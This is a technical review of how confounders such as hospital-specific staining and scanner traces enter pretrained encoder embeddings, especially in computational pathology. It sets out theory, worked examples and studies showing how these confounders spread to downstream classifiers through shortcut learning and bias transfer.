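# How Confounders in Input Data Enter Pretrained Model Representations and Spread to Downstream Tasks

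## Encoded confounders, spurious correlations and corpus bias

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers pretrain on a large, broad dataset so that others can reuse it for many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for systems such as BERT, which processes text, and CLIP, which matches images with text. They also pointed out that every model built on a foundation model inherits its defects.

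A foundation model turns each input into a vector of numbers, which can hold traces of where and how the input was collected, along with the content that later users care about. For a microscope image of a tumour, these traces come from the hospital, the stain and the scanner. A later model trained on such vectors may base its predictions on the hospital instead of the tissue, and it can look accurate until it is used elsewhere. Most research on this problem comes from pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue, and the rest comes from radiology, general image recognition, language and cell biology.

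### Pretraining, embeddings and heads

Pretraining usually uses no task labels. In self-supervised learning, the training task is built from the data themselves. BERT is trained to predict a missing word from the rest of the sentence. SimCLR, a method for images, makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping, recolouring and blurring. It then trains the model to give the two copies similar vectors and different pictures dissimilar ones. No one has to label the pictures, which is a large saving in medicine. The review *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* lists the cost of expert labels among the major bottlenecks of the field.

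The encoder is the part of the model that turns an input into a vector, called an embedding. All possible embeddings make up the representation space, where a shorter distance means greater similarity. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) compared nine pathology encoders whose embeddings ranged from 384 to 2,048 numbers per image.

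A downstream task is a specific job, such as telling tumour from normal tissue. To solve it, a developer gathers a modest set of labelled images, computes their embeddings and trains a small model, called the head, on those embeddings. The simplest head converts a weighted sum into a probability, *p* = σ(*w*·*z* + *b*), where *z* is the embedding, training adjusts *w* and *b*, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If some direction in the embedding correlates with the hospital an image came from, training can put weight on that direction just as it can on one that correlates with the shape of cell nuclei.

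In this arrangement the encoder is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed, so the head can use or ignore what the embedding contains but cannot change it. Full fine-tuning instead adjusts the encoder's weights along with the head. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) tested both methods on image classifiers and found that biases planted during pretraining persisted with both, though full fine-tuning weakened them.

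A probe is built like a head, but researchers train it to predict something nobody wants the model to rely on, such as the hospital. This tests whether the embedding contains that information.

### Why slides of the same disease differ between hospitals

Before a pathologist examines tissue, technicians preserve it chemically, embed it in wax, cut it into very thin sections and mount these on glass. Unstained tissue is nearly transparent, so they add dyes, most often haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then converts the slide into a very large digital image, which software cuts into small square tiles for the encoder.

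Each of these steps varies between laboratories. Kömen and colleagues list fixation, staining protocols, scanners and patient demographics among the causes of visible differences between hospitals. Because two hospitals may serve different populations, "hospital" is not a purely technical variable, and a correction that removed every difference between them could also remove some biological differences.

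Technical differences show most clearly when laboratories handle the same tumours separately. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) used two tissue sections from each of 2,875 patients in a bowel-cancer trial. A British site cut one section 4 micrometres thick, then stained and scanned it. The other was 5 micrometres thick, and a Norwegian site stained it and scanned it on five different machines. Each tumour therefore had six digital versions, and the consistent differences between versions across all patients had little to do with disease. The visual traces that preparation, staining and scanning leave in an image are called the medical centre signature. Biologists call such systematic technical differences between groups of samples batch effects.

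### A two-hospital example

Suppose a developer wants a head that separates malignant from benign tissue, and two hospitals each supply 1,000 training slides. Hospital A is a cancer referral centre, and 900 of its slides are malignant. Hospital B sees mostly routine cases, and 100 of its slides are malignant.

The hospital of origin is a confounder here, meaning a property of the data, other than the signal of interest, that can correlate with the label. Epidemiologists use the word more strictly, for a common cause of the two things being compared, and the hospital does not fit that definition because it does not cause cancer. The association between hospital and diagnosis is a spurious correlation, since it reflects how patients reach these two hospitals and will not hold at a third. These counts give a Cramér's V of 0.8, on a scale that measures association between two categorical variables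 from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

A head could now classify every slide with hospital A's colours as malignant and every other slide as benign. This is a shortcut, a prediction rule that relies on a spurious correlation. It would be right for 1,800 of the 2,000 slides, or 90 per cent, without using any information about the cells. Accuracy would also be 90 per cent on new slides from the same two hospitals in the same proportions, so an ordinary held-out test would not reveal the problem. If referral patterns changed so that each hospital sent half malignant and half benign cases, accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, and if the original pattern reversed, it would fall to 10 per cent.

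Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers also measure accuracy by group. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) defines a group as a pair (*y*, *a*) of a class label *y* and a spurious attribute *a*. The example has four groups. The shortcut is right on every slide in two of them (malignant from A, benign from B) and wrong on every slide in the other two, so its average accuracy is 90 per cent but its worst-group accuracy is zero. Real heads usually combine tissue and hospital cues, so the harm is usually less severe. The paper cites a known case of this pattern, in which pneumonia classifiers relied on the metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals.

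### Three questions with separate answers

When a head fails at a new hospital, "the data were biased" is too vague an explanation, because it covers at least three questions that need different tests.

The source hospital is an encoded confounder if a probe can recover it from the embedding, whether or not any downstream head uses it. Probes have so far recovered the hospital from the embeddings of released pathology encoders, usually with high accuracy. Recoverability alone doesn't show that the confounder dominates the embedding, which can carry a faint trace of the stain and still place tumours next to tumours. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) instead requires that technical effects not dominate the geometry of the representation space.

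A table of labels by hospital shows whether the two are correlated in the downstream training data. This check requires no model, but someone must have recorded which hospital each slide came from. Such correlations can arise from careless data collection alone. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) gives the example of an insect dataset in which every red admiral butterfly happens to be sitting on a flower.

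Corpus bias is any skew, gap, error or false association in the pretraining data. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) studies two forms of it, spurious correlation and the underrepresentation of a group. Outsiders often cannot check for either because the corpus may be proprietary.

*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2019) distinguished biases that affect an entire dataset from biases that happen to correlate with class labels. It dealt with classifiers trained for one task. A foundation model involves two datasets, one for pretraining and one for the downstream task. Different organisations often assemble them years apart, so finding no bias in one is little evidence that the other is unbiased.

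An encoder can record the hospital in every embedding even when its pretraining corpus is balanced. If a corpus has half a million slides from each of two hospitals, with the same diseases in the same proportions, the colours of the stains still differ between the hospitals. *Biased data, biased AI* tested a network pretrained on non-medical objects, so no hospital could have been overrepresented in its pretraining data. On slides that more than 140 institutions had contributed to a public cancer archive, the network's features still identified the contributing institution with 70 per cent accuracy.

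The pretraining corpus still matters. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* reasonably argues that encoders pretrained on slides from many centres should cope better with variation in stain and scanner than encoders pretrained on everyday photographs, though it acknowledges that performance still varies between sites. A varied corpus may weaken a confounder's trace or make other features more prominent, but it is not guaranteed to remove the trace.

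In the reverse case, the pretraining corpus is skewed and the downstream data are clean. Salman and colleagues pretrained a classifier on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did, then adapted it to dog and cat pictures without people. Tabulating the downstream data would not have revealed a problem, but the presence of a person in a test image still affected the adapted model's answers. The same could happen with an encoder pretrained on captioned pathology slides if nearly every caption from hospital A mentions carcinoma. The encoder could then embed hospital A's slides close to those of cancers in general, and a head trained only on slides from hospital B might classify hospital A's benign tissue as malignant.

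Researchers disagree about how hard it is to remove such a planted association. *LEVI* (2024) states in a lemma that fine-tuning on data without a spurious feature may fail to remove that feature's influence from a pretrained model. Wang and Russakovsky agree that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, but found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning dataset could correct it, often with little loss in performance. The two positions are compatible, because leaving a feature out of the new data is a weaker remedy than including examples that contradict the old association.

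An embedding can also encode a confounder that does not correlate with the training labels. If the head is trained on equal shares of malignant and benign slides from each hospital, the hospital alone does not help it predict the diagnosis, even if a probe can easily recover the hospital from the embedding. Conversely, if an embedding held no trace of the hospital, a head on a frozen encoder could not exploit even a perfect correlation between hospital and diagnosis in its training data. Full fine-tuning removes that protection. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* warns that a robust pretrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations in the fine-tuning data, because training can change the encoder so that it encodes a cue it previously left out.

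### Snowballing

In snowballing, one encoded confounder spreads to many downstream tasks (breadth), and its effect grows in tasks where the training data link it to the label (growth).

A flaw in a shared encoder can affect every task built on it, whereas a flaw in a network that one team trained for its own use stayed in that network. If the encoder's features contain a trace of the hospital, a tumour classifier, a survival model and a mutation test can each use that trace as a proxy for something different, because one hospital may have more malignant cases, sicker patients and more patients with a certain mutation. Bommasani and colleagues describe a widely shared model as a single point of failure for this reason. However, the harm can differ between tasks. Henriksen and colleagues tested eight encoders and found that heads built on Hibou-L gave the least consistent survival predictions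 but were about as consistent as the best when predicting spread to the lymph nodes.

A confounder does more harm downstream the more closely it aligns with the label. In the two-hospital example, the rule "A means malignant" is right 50 per cent of the time when both hospitals send an even mix, 70 per cent when the mix is 70 to 30, and 90 per cent when it is 90 to 10. Each slide's embedding is the same in all three cases, but a stronger correlation increases both the reward for using the hospital trace and the number of errors once the correlation breaks. Kömen and colleagues built almost exactly this situation with slides from two Dutch hospitals. With balanced training data, heads on frozen encoders classified tumour tissue with more than 90 per cent accuracy. When all the tumour images in training came from one hospital and all the normal images from the other, and the test set reversed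 the pattern, accuracy fell below chance.

Researchers use several terms for this process. Some write that flaws "propagate" or that downstream models "inherit" them, and Salman and colleagues call it bias transfer. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) takes its term from Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner. In machine learning, a Clever Hans effect is a correct prediction made for the wrong reason, as when a model gives two X-rays of COVID-19 patients similar embeddings because both images contain printed text.

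Papers can use the same words, such as "inherit", for problems with different causes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) describes biases that are "propagated through all downstream predictions". These biases are associations between events and answers in the pretraining data, so they are a form of corpus bias. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute their cases more to the learning algorithm than to the data.

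### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show, under stated assumptions, that a confounder must survive pretraining or that a head must use it, but not how large the effect is in a released model. Experiments that plant a correlation in the pretraining data come closest to proving cause, since the experimenter knows what went in and can train a clean model for comparison, though the planted feature is often artificial. Measurements of released encoders show what the embeddings contain and how strongly it shapes the distances between them. For example, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) uses a robustness index to compare biological similarity with shared origin among neighbouring embeddings. Such measurements don't show whether any head relies on the confounder. Graded downstream tests examine that reliance by holding the encoder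 fixed and varying how closely the confounder and label align. Audits can document failures in models that people use, but rarely isolate the cause. Comparing encoders trained on different corpora can help separate encoding from corpus bias, provided the encoders do not also differ in size, architecture and training method, as they usually do. Repair experiments test an explanation by changing the suspected cause. If weakening the hospital trace restores accuracy at a new hospital, the trace was probably part of the problem.

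## Theory: why pretraining keeps confounders in the embedding

Every pretraining method has an objective, a formula that turns the network's output into a number called the loss. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Information that helps lower the loss tends to stay in the embedding, and information that doesn't affect it may stay too, because the objective doesn't penalize keeping it.

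Training with labels puts some pressure on a network to discard irrelevant details. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and tried to recover image-processing settings from each of its five blocks of layers. Recovery was best after the third block and got worse in the deeper ones. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't use labels, so what the network discards depends on the training task the developer chooses.

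### What each objective rewards

Contrastive learning is the method behind SimCLR. The two altered copies of an image, called views, form a positive pair, and views of other images serve as negatives. In the usual loss, InfoNCE, *z* is the embedding of one view, *z*⁺ that of its partner and *zᵢ*⁻ that of the *i*-th negative:

loss = −log [ exp(*z*·*z*⁺/τ) / ( exp(*z*·*z*⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(*z*·*zᵢ*⁻/τ) ) ]

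The dot product measures similarity, and the temperature τ sets how heavily the most similar negatives count. The loss falls when the network can pick out the partner from the negatives.

Every crop of a slide shares the hospital's stain, so recognising the stain helps a network match crops from the same slide. Suppose a network can recognise only the hospital, and each view comes with 1,000 negatives. Random guessing gives a loss of about 6.9. If two hospitals supply equal shares of the images, recognising the hospital rules out about half the negatives and lowers the loss to about 6.2. With 100 equally represented hospitals, about ten negatives remain and the loss falls to about 2.4. Training on images from more hospitals can therefore make the stain more useful for this task, at least until the network learns finer features that identify the slide by its tissue.

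Self-distillation, used in DINO and DINOv2, needs no negatives. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different views of the same image. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. If both networks gave every image the same vector, their outputs would match perfectly but be useless, a failure known as collapse. *LeJEPA* (2025) lists safeguards against it, including negative samples and teacher-student designs in which only the student learns directly from the error.

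With collapse ruled out, the network must rely on properties that differ between images but stay the same across views of one image. A tumour's growth pattern is one such property, and so is the stain. Stojnić and colleagues describe DINO-type encoders as less sensitive to camera and processing traces than encoders trained on labels or captions. They attribute the remaining sensitivity to the fact that these traces help match views.

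In masked prediction, the network sees part of an image and fills in the rest. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) describes masked autoencoders, which reconstruct the hidden patches, as learning spatial correlations. The patch size and the proportion of the image that is hidden affect how the network combines distant features. Staining creates some of the longest-range correlations in a slide, since the pink in one corner predicts the pink in another.

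A network that does not encode stain colour has a higher reconstruction error. If the average pink differs by *d* between two equally represented hospitals, a network that ignores the hospital minimises its error by predicting the midpoint, which still adds *d*²/4 to its average squared error. Altering the colours before masking does not remove this penalty, because it shifts visible and hidden patches together, and the network must still encode the altered colour to reconstruct the hidden patches.

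Image-text matching, the method behind CLIP, applies a contrastive loss to images and captions. A caption that names a carcinoma rarely names the scanner, but a property that the caption omits can still help match it to its image if that property correlates with what the caption mentions. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions of about 40 million web photographs into 6,238 topics and found that football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

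They then trained encoders with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million such photographs, in which the Cramér's V between topic and camera settings was 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40. Camera traces interfered most with content matching in encoders trained on the most correlated set. The pattern was less clear for how well a probe could recover the settings. This route depends on bias in the corpus, whereas the stain helps an encoder match two views of a slide even when the corpus is perfectly balanced.

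*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 frozen encoders and found that image-text models were, as a group, the most sensitive to such traces. For one version of CLIP, 70 per cent of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), against 54 per cent for a self-supervised DINOv2 model. Some models in the two groups differ little, with 59 per cent for the image-text model SigLIP and 58 per cent for the self-supervised MoCo v3. Ramos and colleagues suspect that image-text models are more sensitive because their pretraining alters images only weakly. That explanation is compatible with captions being correlated with the traces, since the correlation makes a trace useful and weak alterations leave it intact.

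### Spurious connectivity

If matching views rewards both tissue and stain, we still need to explain which of them organises the representation space. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) approached this question through the augmentation graph. Each point in this graph is an altered image, and the weight of the edge between two points reflects how likely both are to come from the same original (*Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning*, 2025). The weight is *w*(*x*, *x*′) = E[*A*(*x*|*x̄*) *A*(*x*′|*x̄*)], where *x̄* is a random original and *A*(*x*|*x̄*) is the probability that alteration turns it into *x*.

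Edges can join different groups. Cropping a malignant image from hospital A down to plain connective tissue gives a view that looks benign but still has the hospital's shade of pink, which links malignant A to benign A. Linking malignant A to malignant B requires an alteration that changes the apparent hospital but leaves the tumour recognisable.

The proof uses two classes, two confounder values and equally large groups. It assumes that the weight of an edge depends only on which properties the two images share:

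- *r*, when they share both class and hospital;
- *s*, when they share the hospital but differ in class (spurious connectivity);
- *c*, when they share the class but differ in hospital (invariant connectivity);
- *o*, when they share neither (opposite connectivity).

The letters here differ from the paper's because α and β swap meanings between the paper's definitions and its proof. Hamidieh and colleagues assume that *r* is the largest weight and *o* the smallest. They also assume that *s* exceeds *c*, meaning that alterations change the apparent class more often than the apparent confounder.

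The following invented weights satisfy these assumptions.

| | Malignant A | Benign A | Malignant B | Benign B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant A | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Benign A | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Malignant B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Benign B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Hamidieh and colleagues study the spectral contrastive loss, a variant that is easier to analyse. According to *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), it has the same population minimum as InfoNCE, apart from a difference in the kernel. Minimising this loss means finding embeddings whose dot products match the table as closely as possible, and the table's eigenvectors give the axes of that solution.

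One axis separates the hospitals, with eigenvalue *r* + *s* − *c* − *o*, here 0.70. Another separates the classes, with eigenvalue *r* − *s* + *c* − *o*, here 0.40. Distance along each axis grows with the square root of its eigenvalue, so on a common scale the hospitals are 0.84 apart and the classes 0.63. A malignant slide from A is therefore closer to a benign slide from A than to a malignant slide from B.

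The two eigenvalues differ by 2(*s* − *c*), so embeddings cluster by hospital when *s* is larger than *c* and by class when *c* is larger. All four groups are the same size, so this shows formally that embeddings can encode a confounder even when the corpus has no skew.

The paper also concludes that a linear head will converge on the confounder. The corollary as printed gives the two margins in the wrong order, and the conclusion also needs a condition on the labels. If the head's training data contain all four groups, the class axis still separates malignant from benign perfectly, however short it is. The longer hospital axis becomes a risk when either axis could explain the labels in the training data.

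To test whether *s* exceeds *c* in practice, Hamidieh and colleagues trained classifiers on CLIP features to distinguish pairs of groups, then ran the classifiers on altered images. They used the percentage error rate as a proxy for connectivity.

| Dataset | Class | Confounder | Spurious | Invariant | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 10.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Coloured MNIST | Digit group | Colour | 31.6 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
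| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 16.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 |
| Waterbirds | Bird type | Land or water background | 25.3 | 11.2 | 7.8 |

Spurious connectivity was higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on MetaShift. But the proxy is imprecise. If CLIP's features describe birds poorly, a classifier may confuse two bird types on the same background even when the alterations change little. The encoders in the study were also trained without colour jitter, the random colour changes most likely to break a colour-based confounder.

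If connectivity matters more than group size, balancing the pretraining data should help little. Hamidieh and colleagues tried three ways of balancing the data used to pretrain SimSiam, which matches views without negatives, and then trained heads on balanced labels. None of the three helped consistently. Repeating images from the small groups raised worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA but lowered it by 19.4 points on a version of CIFAR-10 with coloured lines across the images. These results fit the theory, but repeating images, or discarding them from the large groups, could itself harm pretraining.

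### Which features survive

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that a low InfoNCE loss does not determine which features an encoder keeps. In their terms, an encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of embeddings is the same for every value of the feature, and distinguishes it if different values occupy separate regions. They assume that features are independent and uniformly distributed, and let the number of negatives go to infinity. Under these assumptions, for any feature, an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it can both reach the lowest possible loss. An encoder that keeps the stain and loses the shape of the nuclei could therefore reach the same loss as one that keeps the shape.

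Training longer or better doesn't necessarily help either. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture. When an encoder had a lower loss, a linear head trained on it predicted colour more accurately but shape and texture less accurately. A low temperature improved accuracy on shape and texture but reduced it on colour.

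They also proved that minimising the loss suppresses any feature that is the same in the positive pair and all the negatives. In pathology, this means the hospital trace is useful because training batches mix hospitals. If every negative came from the same hospital as the positive pair, recognising the hospital would not help find the partner.

When several solutions reach the same loss, the training algorithm determines which one the model learns. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) analysed a linear encoder in which each feature has its own direction and variance. A high variance means that the feature separates the examples well. If the embedding has too few dimensions for all the features and the class feature is not among those with the largest variances, some optimal solutions still keep the class feature, but the one with the smallest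 weights drops it completely. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, tends towards simple solutions, and it did so in their simulations. Whether it generally finds the smallest-weight solution for this kind of objective is an open question.

A larger embedding can hold more features. Xue and colleagues added irrelevant random bits to CIFAR-10 images and trained networks of different widths. From width 4 to width 128, class accuracy rose from 86.7 to 97.7 per cent and subclass accuracy from 34.4 to 76.7 per cent. The extra width protects the class feature but does not push the network to drop the irrelevant one, so a large pathology encoder can be excellent at recognising tumours and still encode which hospital an image came from.

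Extra dimensions do not help in the setting of another theorem, where each image has its own irrelevant feature and the alterations disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant one intact. The smallest-weight solution then loses the class feature at any embedding size. The closest match in pathology may be the staining of a single slide, which identifies that slide more precisely than the hospital's general style does.

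*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies training on labelled data where the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. When the data also contain a simple spurious feature, training picks up that feature instead, even with enough examples to learn the true rule if the feature were absent. The proof does not cover self-supervised pretraining, but it supports the idea that training tends to learn an easy cue over a harder one that would generalise.

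### Stronger colour alteration

If the stain helps because it survives alteration, developers could alter colour more strongly. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives some theoretical support for this, with performance guarantees for contrastive pretraining when alterations connect the images within each class. In the four-group model, changing colours at random can make hospital A's tumours look like hospital B's, which raises *c*.

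If the two hospitals differed only in colour and the alteration erased colour completely, the edge weights would not depend on the hospital. Then *r* would equal *c* and *s* would equal *o*, so the hospital eigenvalue, *r* + *s* − *c* − *o*, would be zero, and the best embedding would contain no hospital axis.

In experiments on photographs, altering the training images had a large but partial effect. When Stojnić and colleagues added colour jitter, blur and greyscale conversion to the training of an ImageNet classifier, it became much less sensitive to both processing and camera traces. Its accuracy on sketches of the same objects rose from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent. Blur alone reduced sensitivity to the processing traces but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera traces, which suggests that a single alteration rarely removes every part of a signature.

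DINOv2 was trained on everyday photographs with the same three alterations. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* still found that the source hospital of lymph-node images could be predicted from DINOv2's embeddings with 91 per cent balanced accuracy. Colour jitter covers a limited range, and changing colour does not remove other differences between hospitals' images, such as section thickness and scan sharpness.

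Stronger jitter may also make an encoder lose diagnostic information, by training it to treat light and dark versions of a nucleus as equivalent. Unusually dark nuclei are one sign pathologists use to recognise cancer. In immunohistochemistry, a technique that makes a chosen protein visible, the depth of a brown dye is often the test result. In the four-group model, such jitter raises *s* along with *c*, because it makes malignant and benign tissue from one hospital look more alike.

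The outcome can be even worse when alterations are uneven, as in the theorem of Xue and colleagues. If jitter scrambles the darkness of the nuclei but leaves the scanner's sharpness alone, it disturbs the diagnostic feature and preserves a confounder. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives an error bound with a similar trade-off. The bound depends partly on the smallest distance between altered images of the same class and partly on the largest distance between altered versions of one image. Stronger alteration should reduce the first distance and increase the second, so the best strength depends on the task. An encoder built for many tasks must be trained with a single alteration policy, even though colour is useful in some of those tasks and misleading in others.

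### How strongly an encoder keeps the hospital

These proofs show that pretraining can keep a confounder, but not how strongly a particular encoder will keep it. They rely on linear models, independent features or four idealised groups, and nobody knows the values of *s* and *c* for a real pathology corpus. Network architecture, training time and data order may also matter, and the four-group model includes none of them.

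Released encoders differ widely in how strongly the hospital affects their representations. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* tested 20 pathology encoders on the lymph-node images, and a probe identified the hospital from every encoder's representations with at least 91 per cent balanced accuracy. The paper also scored each image from −1, where the hospital dominates its position in the representation space, to 1, where biology does. The median score ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, although Hibou-L and CONCH both identified tumour tissue with about 97 per cent accuracy.

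Even the type of objective does not reliably predict how sensitive an encoder is to confounders. Image-text encoders were the most sensitive group on everyday photographs, but CONCH, which learnt from pathology images with captions, did not follow that pattern. Under the theory, this could be because pathology captions correlate less with the hospital than web captions do with the camera, or because CONCH's training images differ in some other way.

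## Theory: why a downstream model uses an encoded confounder

A head can put weight on any part of the embedding that helps predict the label, including information about the hospital. A two-feature model shows exactly how much weight that information gets.

### A worked example

Let *y* be the diagnosis (+1 for malignant, −1 for benign) and *c* the hospital (+1 for A, −1 for B), with equal numbers of each. Their correlation in the downstream training data is *r*. At *r* = 0.8 the hospital points to the right diagnosis on 90 per cent of slides, as in the earlier two-hospital example. The embedding consists of two numbers:

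*z*₁ = α(*y* + ε), *z*₂ = γ*c*

The first is a biological feature of scale α, with added noise ε of variance σ². The second is a hospital feature of scale γ, with no noise. This is only an illustration, since real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and spread both signals across them.

The head predicts *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ and calls a slide malignant if the result is positive. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, λ(*w*₁² + *w*₂²), which discourages large weights. What matters for the prediction is each weight multiplied by the scale of its feature, so let *v*₁ = α*w*₁ and *v*₂ = γ*w*₂. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

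*A v*₁ + *r v*₂ = 1 and *r v*₁ + *B v*₂ = *r*, where *A* = 1 + σ² + λ/α² and *B* = 1 + λ/γ²

Their solution is:

*v*₁ = (*B* − *r*²) / (*AB* − *r*²) and *v*₂ = *r*(*A* − 1) / (*AB* − *r*²)

With σ² = 1, λ = 0.1, α = 1 and *r* = 0.8, we compare two encoders that differ only in γ. A slide is conflicting if its hospital points to the wrong diagnosis, such as a benign slide from A. We calculate error rates assuming Gaussian noise.

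| | γ = 1 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective weight on biology, *v*₁ | 0.275 | 0.461 |
| Effective weight on hospital, *v*₂ | 0.527 | 0.039 |
| Errors on conflicting slides | 82% | 18% |
| Errors on all other slides | 0.2% | 14% |
| Average errors at *r* = 0.8 | 8% | 14% |
| Average errors if *r* falls to 0 after training | 41% | 16% |

The sign of *z*₂ always identifies the hospital in both embeddings, and only the scale of *z*₂ differs. A feature one tenth the size needs ten times the weight to have the same effect on the prediction, which makes the penalty a hundred times larger. A linear probe that scores 100 per cent on both encoders therefore doesn't show which one is more dangerous. A nearest-neighbour probe is more informative here because distances depend on scale.

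The more dangerous head also makes fewer errors in an ordinary test, 8 per cent against 14. A developer who compared the two encoders on slides from the same two hospitals would therefore pick the one that produces the more dangerous head.

A small scale gives no protection without a penalty, because γ drops out of the formulas. Both encoders then lead to errors on 89 per cent of conflicting slides. Rescaling each feature to the same variance, a common step before training a head, has almost the same effect, with errors on 86 per cent of conflicting slides for both encoders.

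The hospital's weight also depends on the noise in the biological feature. If σ² and λ are both zero, then *A* = 1 and the hospital gets no weight at any correlation below 1, because biology alone predicts every label perfectly. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a similar result for linear regression on many features. In their model, the label depends only on core features and random label noise, and the spurious features correlate with the core ones. They measure reliance by swapping in an unrelated core feature, such as a truck in front of a boat's blue background, and checking whether the output still follows the original label. Without a penalty, the expected reliance is zero if there are enough examples to determine the weights.

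Adding a penalty makes the model's reliance on the confounder positive. Under further assumptions about the data, Bombari and Mondelli showed that the penalty with the lowest test loss on data like the training data lies in a range where this reliance is above zero and still rising with the penalty. The usual practice of choosing the penalty by validation at the training hospitals therefore favours some use of the confounder.

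Their experiments also support the role of scale. They used regression to separate boats from trucks in 10,000 small photographs. The regression relied less on the backgrounds after they were altered so that less of their variation lay in a few dominant directions. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* similarly found that, among pathology encoders, heads lost less accuracy to a hospital shortcut when biology dominated the distances between embeddings.

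### Inherited weights that fine-tuning leaves alone

In the ridge example, the head learns the association from its own training data. An association can also come from pretraining and persist in a downstream task whose data don't contain it. Salman and colleagues explain this with a linear model trained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on a small one.

For logistic regression, the gradient on one example is (σ(*w*·*x*) − *t*)*x*, where *x* is the input, *t* is the label (0 or 1) and σ(·) turns a score into a probability. This gradient is always a multiple of *x*, so every update lies in the span of the fine-tuning inputs, which is the set of all their linear combinations. The weights keep their pretrained values along any direction perpendicular to that span.

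Suppose that *x*₁ is 1 if an image shows a certain scanner artefact and 0 otherwise, and that *x*₂ is +1 for malignant-looking tissue and −1 for benign-looking tissue. Pretraining linked the artefact to cancer and set the weights to (1.5, 0.5). None of the fine-tuning images shows the artefact. For a malignant image, *x* = (0, 1), the score is 0.5 and the predicted probability of malignancy is 0.62. A gradient step of size 1 moves the weights to (1.5, 0.88). Further steps also change only the second weight, because *x*₁ is always 0.

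If training stops at (1.5, 1), a benign image without the artefact scores −1, which means a 27 per cent probability of cancer. The same image with the artefact scores 0.5, or 62 per cent.

The same thing can happen when a confounder is present but never varies in the fine-tuning data. Suppose a model codes hospital A as +1 and hospital B as −1, with an inherited hospital weight of 1.5 and an intercept that starts at zero. Fine-tuning uses only slides from B, half of them malignant. At first the hospital weight lowers every score by 1.5. Gradient descent with equal step sizes removes that error by lowering the hospital weight to 0.75 and raising the intercept to 0.75. The two cancel at hospital B but add up to 1.5 at hospital A, so A's slides get the same push towards "malignant" as before fine-tuning.

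Smaller datasets leave more directions unchanged. With 100 labelled images and 1,024 features, at least 924 directions receive no updates. Salman and colleagues also assume fewer examples than dimensions.

The strict result doesn't hold with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. A weight with no gradient decays towards zero, but often very slowly. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned a cat-and-dog classifier on 970 images for 25 passes, with a peak learning rate of 0.005, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.00005. Those settings would shrink such a weight by less than 0.03 per cent over the whole run. Halving it would take roughly 280,000 steps at the peak rate, and the run had about 100. In contrast, the exact solution to ridge regression doesn't depend on the starting weights and gives zero weight to any direction absent from the data.

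Training a nonlinear network on an image without the artefact can still change how the network responds to the artefact, because many features share the same weights. This change can weaken or strengthen the inherited association, so the linear argument does not necessarily hold for full fine-tuning. When Salman and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, a planted association affected several architectures less than it affected ResNet-18, their main one.

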